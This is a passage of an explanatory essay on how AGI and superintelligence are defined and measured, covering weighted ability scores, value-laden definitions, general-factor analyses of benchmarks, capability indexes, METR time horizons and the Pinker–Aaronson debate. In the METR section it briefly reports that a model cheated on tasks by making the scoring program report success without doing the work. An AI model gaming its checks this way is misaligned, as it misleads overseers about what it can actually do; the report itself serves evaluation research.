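Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights would also be reasonable. If storing memories counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32% instead of 57%. But GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it would rank higher with any positive weights, which makes the ranking much more secure than either model's score.

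The weights also don't affect whether a system counts as an AGI in this sense, because that takes a score of 100%, which requires full marks for every ability. The list of abilities and the standard for full marks do affect it. The list leaves out physical skills, and the example questions are in English. The standard is higher than "well-educated" suggests, since Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, and many university graduates would presumably score lower.

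Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the points, because this lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. He considers other averages that penalise uneven scores. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 30, and their harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, is 18. Fourati's measure averages over a range of such means. Using nearly the same ability scores, GPT-5 gets 58% by the ordinary average, 24% by Fourati's measure and 16% by the geometric mean.

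Even the 16% depends on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which would have made the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would have given a geometric mean of about 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the underlying objection. They warn that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited because it couldn't store any new memories, and they recommend reporting all ten scores, not just the total.

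Anyone defining machine intelligence also has to decide whether a workaround counts. Language models can partly make up for poor long-term memory by reading a very long text, such as a record of previous work, each time they start. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as hiding a weakness. Legg and Hutter would count only the results, because their definition doesn't depend on what happens inside an agent.

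### Choices that express values

| Definition | What it measures | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward in all environments a computer can describe | A programming language, and a preference for simple environments |
| Chollet | Efficiency at acquiring new skills | The range of tasks, and how much each is worth |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Abilities that psychologists test in people | The list of abilities, their weights and the standard for full marks |

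Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that nobody can make choices like these on purely technical grounds. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The word "intelligent" both describes and praises. Philosophers call such words thick concepts, and "healthy" is another.
2. Anyone who defines or measures a thick concept has to decide what counts and how much.
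3. Because the word praises whatever it applies to, these decisions express a view about what is worth valuing.
4. "AGI" has the same problem, because it too involves a judgement about what counts as good behaviour, this time in a machine.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition gives paid work more importance than, say, caring for a relative. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other, and choosing the better test of intelligence requires deciding what we want machines to do.

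The argument is convincing about definitions, but it doesn't make the results a matter of opinion. Once people have agreed on the coffee test, whether a robot made the coffee is a fact. Doctors chose the body mass index at which obesity begins because they care about health, but their patients' weights are still real. Values also matter less when one system is ahead in every ability anyone cares about. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state the values in their definitions openly rather than try to remove them, and to give the people AI affects a say in those values.

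People have little reason to argue about how to define a centimetre, because calling someone 180 cm tall, unlike calling them intelligent, isn't a compliment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that competent speakers will always disagree about certain words in politics, art and morality, partly because those words express approval as well as describe. The paper expects arguments about AGI to continue for the same reason.

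### Where AGI begins

"AGI" resembles "tall" more than "height", because it usually marks a threshold. Even with a single agreed score, nobody could say why a system becomes an AGI at 90% and not at 89%. This is the sorites paradox again. MIRI quotes several AI researchers who reject the idea of human-level AI as ill-defined, and replies with the example of self-driving cars. In the 1980s, an experimental vehicle could steer round bends and avoid obstacles but was not ready for public roads. In 1995, a car crossed the United States while driving itself 98.2% of the time. Google's cars later drove themselves more than 500,000 miles without an accident, but still had trouble with snow. Although people could disagree about which of these was the first self-driving car, engineers still made progress because they could measure accident rates and how long a car could drive without help.

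If people agree on the scale, a disputed threshold may matter only briefly. Suppose a boy grows 5 cm a year, and one person thinks "tall" begins at 175 cm while another thinks it begins at 180 cm. They will disagree about him for one year. The score that Hendrycks and colleagues use rose by about 12 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that pace, two people who set the threshold at 80% and 100% would disagree for less than two years, though the last points could be much harder to gain.

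People who use different scales can disagree for much longer, because a system may improve on one scale and hardly change on the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. It tests the claim against five kinds of definition. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance, but failed under Chollet's definition, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which rates systems by how well and how broadly they perform. There was too little evidence to decide whether it passed under definitions based on replacing human workers. The paper's only author did all the scoring, and newer systems might get different verdicts.

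The paper also points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human" leaves a lot open, including which humans, which tasks and how much effort they put in. *The Measure of All Minds* is a book about measuring intelligence, and its author says in a post published by Cambridge University Press that technology is making "human-level" harder to interpret. If an accountant can use a spreadsheet, for example, it is unclear whether the human level includes what the spreadsheet does.

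### Forecasts

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites surveys in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Some respondents may have allowed time for employers to replace their workers, but that alone would hardly take 69 years. The wording probably affected people's answers more than the difference in meaning justifies.

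The experts were also uncertain about when machines would meet each definition. They gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027, twenty years before their median date.

A gap between two groups' AGI forecasts is weak evidence of how much the definition matters, because the forecasters may differ too. Suppose the users of a forecasting website expect AGI in 2030 and a panel of economists expects it in 2050. The website may use an easier definition, or its users may expect faster progress. One could find out by asking both groups to forecast under both definitions.

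### Contracts

A contract that depends on AGI needs a way to decide whether AGI has been achieved. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a 2024 report by the news website TechCrunch that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check whether a system had met this condition, whereas most definitions of AGI provide no such clear test. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, products such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

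The profit condition can also conflict with the definition in OpenAI's charter. An AI system might outperform humans at most paid work and still make little profit because competitors sell equally good systems at low prices. It would then be AGI under the charter but not under the profit condition.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that it also matters who chose the definition. A company that would profit from a particular verdict on AGI is like one that writes the safety standards for its own products. Its definition may be good, but other people have reason to want an independent check. The paper recommends asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who can change it, who certifies that a system meets it, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

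Many rules about AI can avoid the word "AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues separately define AI that could create a pandemic and AI that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and note that some dangerous types of AI could arrive before AGI. A government that wanted to restrict such systems could test for those abilities without deciding whether the systems were generally intelligent.

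## AI systems: do their test scores reflect one general capability?

AI developers test their models on dozens of benchmarks, so researchers can check, as Spearman did with schoolchildren, whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. They usually do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank-order correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. The median was 0.79 for two tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

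### A strong first factor

In *AI Cartography* (2026), the largest study of what explains such correlations, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues used the answers of more than 4,000 openly available language models to the questions in six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures. One with six unrelated abilities fitted the correlations worst, and one with a single ability did better. They chose a structure in which each answer depends on both a general factor and a factor specific to that benchmark, though some other structures fitted about as well.

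Other researchers' estimates of how much of the variance in scores a single factor explains range from about half to 90%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. One factor explained 90% of the variance among the only 19 models with results on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The share was 75% for the models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 65.6% in an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, summarised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half.

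| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |

For comparison, the average for human mental tests in non-Western countries was 46%. But these percentages depend on the method. Krakauer and Epoch AI used principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores chosen to capture as much variance as possible, including variance due to error. Factor analysis is meant to model only the variance the tests share.

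The share of variance that the first principal component explains also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of *k* tests correlates at *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. For five tests, that is 20% even if they don't correlate at all, and 44% if they correlate at 0.3.

The *ADELE technical blog* reports that a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The study covered only 29 models. The blog also attributes such conflicting results to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human ability, and AI systems may need a different collection.

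### Why models improve at everything together

Thomson used dice to show that a general factor can appear without a general ability. With AI models, several things other than a general ability could produce a general factor.

The simplest explanation for the correlation between AI test scores is time. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because older children have more of both. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age, but most studies of AI mix old and new models. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47% of the variance in school mathematics scores and 72% in science scores. If release date were the only link between the two tests, their scores would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58, by the rule used in Spearman's one-factor model.

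Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend, leaving only how far each model scored above or below what was typical for its release date. All ten correlations between the five tests were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. So time explains part of the factor but not most of it.

Size is another candidate. Hardy and colleagues found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them, scored consistently higher on the general factor. On five of the six benchmarks, size had little relation to the part of the score that the general factor didn't explain. The exception was a test of general knowledge, on which larger models did even better than their general factor scores would predict.

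Developers can train a larger version of the same model and see how its test scores change, whereas nobody can give a person a larger brain. If the scores rise on every test, size is one of the causes. The abilities could still be separate, because a larger model may have room for more of many different skills, much as steroids strengthen all of a person's muscles.

Developers also train nearly all language models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. These collections include chemistry, law and computer code, so gathering more and better text is likely to improve a model at all three. This resembles Shalizi's suggestion that good food and schooling could raise separate human abilities together.

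Finally, Hardy and colleagues point out that many of their 4,000 entries are versions of a few base models that someone has trained a little further, merged or compressed. Suppose one base model is good at mathematics and law, another is bad at both, and volunteers publish 100 slightly altered copies of each. Scores in mathematics and law would correlate almost perfectly across the 200 entries, even though the entries represent only two independent cases. When Hardy and colleagues controlled for who had contributed each model, the link between model size and the general factor remained.

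Epoch AI sums up the possibilities as two imaginary worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work, but developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

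A training experiment could distinguish them. If a developer trained a model only on mathematics and it then got much better at, say, planning a journey, that would be evidence for the deep world. Epoch AI suggests checking indirectly, by seeing whether models' scores on an unusual new benchmark follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so it's hard for them to tell which benchmarks are unusual.

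### What one factor leaves out

After removing the first component, Epoch AI found a second that was barely distinguishable from chance. Models with high scores on it were good at using software to carry out tasks, but worse than expected at vision and mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding and similar tasks had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

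Krakauer looked for smaller groups of abilities by removing the first component from his five tests and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that the general factor had hidden trade-offs between specialised abilities. But removing the component would produce roughly that average even if there were no trade-offs. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities with equal variances that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4.

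The leftovers for competition mathematics and science correlated at +0.59, and those for school mathematics and programming at +0.53. These tests may well form two clusters, as verbal and spatial tests do in people, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. On four of the tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four released from September 2024. Four models are very few for this analysis. By then, the best models were also close to the maximum score on some of these tests, and small errors can hide a correlation when scores hardly differ.

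Hardy and colleagues found signs of a trade-off in a much larger sample. Models trained to follow instructions in a chat format scored higher on the factor specific to instruction-following, but lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. The researchers also ranked the models by the general factor alone, with other influences removed. This ranking correlated with the original leaderboard at 0.86, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. As with height, the order was fairly reliable across the whole range but unreliable among models with similar scores.

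Adding more components describes the scores better, but those components may not correspond to abilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that five components accounted for about 97% of the variance in 32 benchmarks, but most did not match any recognisable subject.

### Models and tests on one scale

Old models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, and new models get nearly everything right on the oldest. Comparing them takes a scale that covers both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one with a single equation:

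score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

- *C* is the capability of the model.
- *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale.
- *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases.
- σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score σ(−1.6), or 17%, and GPT-5 would score σ(2.6), or 93%.

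A computer program estimates *C*, *D* and *α* by trying different values for every model and benchmark until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. It can compare two models that haven't taken the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

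The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding 1 to every *C* and *D* changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Halving every *C* and *D* and doubling every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which uses the same approach, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

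On that index, GPT-5's score is 1.15 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the ratio would be 1.67, and the index would fit the data equally well. So nobody can use the index to say that one model is 15% more capable than another.

Differences between scores are more meaningful, but only if the equation's S-shaped curve is correct. If it is, each ten-point gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer on any one benchmark by the same amount, whether a model starts from 100 or 140. Equal steps in IQ likewise depend on an assumed curve, in that case a normal one.

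Ho and colleagues say they used a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it cannot fully capture what a model can do. It still predicts scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. When one model leads on coding and another on images, no choice of *C* can reproduce both results.

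The index's recent leaders have different strengths. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. Neither model leads in both subjects, so which one is ahead overall depends on how much weight each subject gets.

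A two-point gap is also small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Epoch AI has since switched to a different statistical model. According to Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. That is eight points above Astra's earlier score, or about seven months' progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. Some of the difference may not be progress, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, which can change earlier scores by a few points.

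### Hours of human work

METR measures AI models using an existing unit, time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and has a model attempt the same ones. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and a model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Because the unit is time, a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one.

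However, twice as long does not mean twice as capable. A thermometer's mercury column also has a length with a true zero, but doubling that length does not double the temperature.

The horizon also depends on the chosen success rate. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, and its 50% horizon is eight hours. Its odds are 1 to 1 at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1 at two hours. Odds of 4 to 1 are a success rate of 80%, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

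Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's horizons. When the Epoch index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The agreement between two such different methods is encouraging, but both sets of figures rise with release date, which makes agreement more likely.

The horizon estimate for a single model can be much less certain than these figures appear. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model might cheat by making the scoring program report success without doing the task. The estimate is higher if such attempts count as successes rather than failures. METR described the figures as not robust, and it considers any measurement above 16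 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The highest of the three is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At five index points per doubling, that is a difference of 23 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 and equals over a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. By contrast, reasonable ways of measuring height differ by about a centimetre, which a boy growing 5 cm a year gains in ten weeks.

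GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to Chollet's puzzles, also varied widely depending on the software used to run the test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models.

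Both scores are correct, because "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" isn't a single number unless you specify the test software. Measuring people in a different posture hardly changes who is taller than whom, but test software can suit one model much better than another, in which case the ranking also depends on the software.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that needs no benchmark tasks. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain these predictions are. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8.

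In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks perplexity is a useful but incomplete measure. It varies with the text and with how a developer splits that text into pieces, and it leaves out everything a model learns in later stages of training. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about equal perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. The Epoch index puts even the earlier GPT-5 more than 20 points above GPT-4. Perplexity seems to measure one ingredient of capability.

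### Hard tasks solved, easy tasks failed

A model can score at the top of general scales and still disappoint at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and none met the standard it expects of its employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression rather than a measurement, though he says most feedback on the model has been negative.

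Some benchmarks are designed to expose such weaknesses. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced one that uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and reported that they struggled. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, but when it came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Models at that time could already answer science questions that most people could not.

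These results are hard to fit on any scale that includes both people and models. In the equation, an ordinary person would need a higher *C* than the models to explain the ARC-AGI-3 results, but a lower *C* to explain the science results. However, Astra scored at least 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 only six months later, so a particular weakness may not last.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of mind "strange intelligence", in contrast to "familiar intelligence", which resembles that of humans. They criticize the linear model, in which AI starts as a narrow tool, climbs to the human level and then passes it. They compare this model to hiking up a mountain, where every path to the summit passes the three-quarter mark. They say that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

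Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems differ from people in how they work, how they learn and what they are for.
2. We should therefore expect them to have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses.
3. If so, one result can't tell us about the rest of a system's abilities in the way it might for a person.

Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but IQ scores predict other abilities only because those abilities are correlated in people. A model's success or failure on one test therefore isn't enough to infer its other abilities.

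Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of a strange failure comes from programs that recognise objects in pictures. A change too slight for people to notice can make such a program label a picture wrongly. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people don't see. This counts against critics who have taken the mistakes to mean that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

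Part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against a single scale is that it loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities correlate weakly. Among language models, the correlations are strong on current benchmarks, so ranking two models on one scale loses less information than their argument suggests. Their argument is stronger against placing models and people on the same scale. It would also apply to comparisons among models if the correlations turned out to hold only on the kinds of test that developers try to do well on.

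### Two readings of the same curves

More test scores may not settle this disagreement. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace it to two ideas of intelligence. Realists, in their sense, think that intelligence is one universal capacity that science can discover, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists think that there are many separate capacities, each suited to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common measure for them all.

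Each side can fit the main findings about AI into its own view:

| Finding | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on many tests rise smoothly as models grow | Models are getting closer to general intelligence | Developers have succeeded in optimising for tests that people chose |
| A skill appears suddenly at a certain size | A new ability has emerged | The scoring makes gradual progress look sudden |
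| A model fails at planning | A component is missing, and engineers can add it | The model works in a fundamentally different way from a human mind |

Oldenburg and colleagues cite the 2023 paper claiming that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence as an example of a realist reading. For pluralism, they cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that success at narrow tasks is a first step towards general intelligence. She quotes an engineer who compared calling it a first step to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

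Evidence can settle some of these disputes. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Accuracy on each step has improved gradually, but the share of tasks solved has risen steeply. Researchers can check whether a sudden gain arose this way by scoring the steps separately.

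Other disputes are about what counts as the same problem. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distances and directions they have walked. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. No measurement of ants will settle whether they and people are solving the same problem. Realists say that both are planning a route and have different solutions. Pluralists reply that "planning a route" is a description that human observers impose on the ant.

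Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralists count every way of coping with an environment as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists should then compare systems by other properties, such as how dangerous each one is to other agents.

Realism in this sense is also a much stronger claim than most uses of a general score require. Someone can rank language models on the Epoch index because their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, without believing that ants, people and GPT-6 Astra all have different amounts of one universal capacity. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for such intermediate positions, and many benchmarks reflect one by reporting a separate score for each subject and then adding them up.

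## Superintelligence: what the arguments need from the word

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which uses the word for any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". This definition does not mention a scale of intelligence. To apply it, someone would compare a machine with people in each domain, such as chess, medical diagnosis or negotiation, and check whether the machine was far ahead in nearly all of them.

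Superintelligence in this sense is close to dominance over humans. It is easier to achieve in one respect, because "virtually all" permits a few exceptions, but harder in another, because "greatly" rules out a narrow lead. Some exceptions are unavoidable. For example, no machine can greatly exceed people at noughts and crosses, because a careful child can draw against perfect play.

If a machine outperforms a person in most domains but not all, the weights given to the domains matter, but only a little. Suppose the machine is three standard deviations ahead in 95 out of 100 domains and three behind in the other five. The person would have the higher weighted total only if those five domains received more than half of the total weight. Similarly, nobody doubts that a car is larger than a person, even though the car is shorter.

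IEEE's *hyper intelligence*, a reference page from an association of engineers, notes that "virtually all" rules out systems that are superior only at a limited set of tasks, so a chess program does not count. Borderline cases remain, because the definition doesn't specify how many domains are "virtually all" or how far ahead is "greatly". It also doesn't specify which humans a machine must outperform. A machine could be far ahead of any one scientist and still behind ten thousand scientists who specialise and correct one another's mistakes.

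### An official name

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which gave the term a different meaning. The stated reason, in the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the field got its name. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described Trump as trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

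The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever "artificial intelligence" already means in federal law, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, which quotes the passage. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* applies the latter term to machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The definition doesn't require a system to match humans at anything, so a program that recommends films could qualify.

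Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" the same day. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* describe the accord's four layers of controls and audits without mentioning a definition. The US government also used the term that month for planned talks with China. China's statement called them an AI dialogue, so the talks evidently didn't depend on an agreed meaning.

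A definition could matter later. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose one for federal law, and Arnold & Porter point out that if Congress adopted it, it could change which products existing laws cover. If Congress used Bostrom's wording, a court might have to decide how much better than a human a system must be to "greatly exceed" one.

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

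Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that superhuman AI is a myth and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He complains that people imagine intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels, that can rise from a small animal to a genius and then far beyond. In his view there are many kinds of thinking, and each animal or machine has its own mixture, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at most other things.

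Kelly's examples show that many pairs of minds have no clear order, just as a washing machine is neither clearly larger nor clearly smaller than a person. But other pairs could be clearly ordered. Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction would be false if someone built a machine that surpassed people at everything, so he must understand "do all we do better" well enough to deny that it will ever apply to one entity.

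Kelly's better argument for the prediction itself is that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't do each thing as well as a machine built only for that. This may be true, but he is comparing general machines with specialised ones, not with people. If the best human chess player had a rating of 2,850, a general-purpose AI 3,000 and a dedicated chess program 3,600, the general-purpose AI would usually lose to the chess program but still beat every human. People have to make trade-offs too, and Kelly stresses how specialised human minds are. Trade-offs would rule out superintelligence only if they kept general machines below the human level in many domains.

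### Superman and a faster Einstein

Steven Pinker made a related case in 2022, in two debates with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In the first, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker defines intelligence roughly as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He points out that a basketball strategy can be clever for a team trying to win and stupid for one trying to lose. He infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and expects "better and better gadgets" instead of a superintelligence.

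The second debate, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, began when the blogger Sarah Constantin asked why Pinker, who has defended the general factor *g* in human intelligence, thought it made no sense to imagine more of it than any person has. He replied that *g* only describes differences among people, within the human range. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines often have good suspension and sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by imagining a higher rating.

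He also compared superintelligence to "superpower". Anyone can list Superman's abilities, such as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognise him on sight. But no single kind of physiology would provide all these abilities. Although steroids make people stronger and faster, no dose will make them fly. Engineers have instead built separate machines that fly, detect X-rays or lift heavy loads.

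The car rating is a good reason not to treat *g* as a recipe for building AI. It is not an objection to Bostrom's definition, which concerns only how well a system performs and allows its abilities to come from a hundred separate mechanisms. The comparison with Superman does count against the assumption that scaling up a single ingredient will produce every ability on the list.

Aaronson admits that he can't define superintelligence. He instead describes something that he thinks nearly everyone would call superintelligent:

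1. If thinking is a kind of computation, a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron.
2. A faster computer could run the same simulation at a thousand times the speed.
3. The simulated Einstein would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. The real one took ten years to get from special to general relativity, so the copy might need less than four days.
4. Programmers could add simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, and let thousands of copies work together.

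He doesn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He uses the example to argue that superintelligence is possible in principle, which would leave only the engineering question of whether people can achieve it.

Pinker objected that Einstein was unexceptional in many areas, since he resisted quantum physics and thought only a world government could save humanity. A faster Einstein would give the same bad advice sooner. This is a fair objection to step 3, because someone brilliant in only a few domains doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, however fast they think. It is weaker against step 4, which adds people with other talents.

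Pinker also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of theories, searching a thousand times as fast covers only about ten more choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson answered that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for ignoring nearly all the wrong theories before anyone sped it up.

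Pinker's last objection is that science also needs experiments, which take time. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems, and says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new without a collider. The size of the effect depends on how much of the work is thinking:

| Share of a project spent thinking | Overall gain if thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast |
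|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times |

These figures assume that the fast thinkers need the same experiments as everyone else. They might choose better ones, and Kelly accepts that computer simulations can narrow down which experiments are needed. The delay limits what a sped-up Einstein could achieve, but it doesn't make him harder to describe.

### Incoherent or only impossible

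In the second debate, Pinker accepted that people can define "superintelligence", just as they can define "perpetual motion machine". He said he had called superintelligence incoherent because he doubted that any physical thing could fit the definition.

Aaronson replied that these are different complaints. He called a concept coherent if people could recognise an example of it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent because everyone knows what one would do, even though it is physically impossible. A square circle isn't coherent, because someone told to make one wouldn't know what to make. Pinker objected that people could also claim they would recognise a square circle, by its four equal sides and its points all equally far from the centre. He thought superintelligence was a projection of human imagination that matched no single thing in the world.

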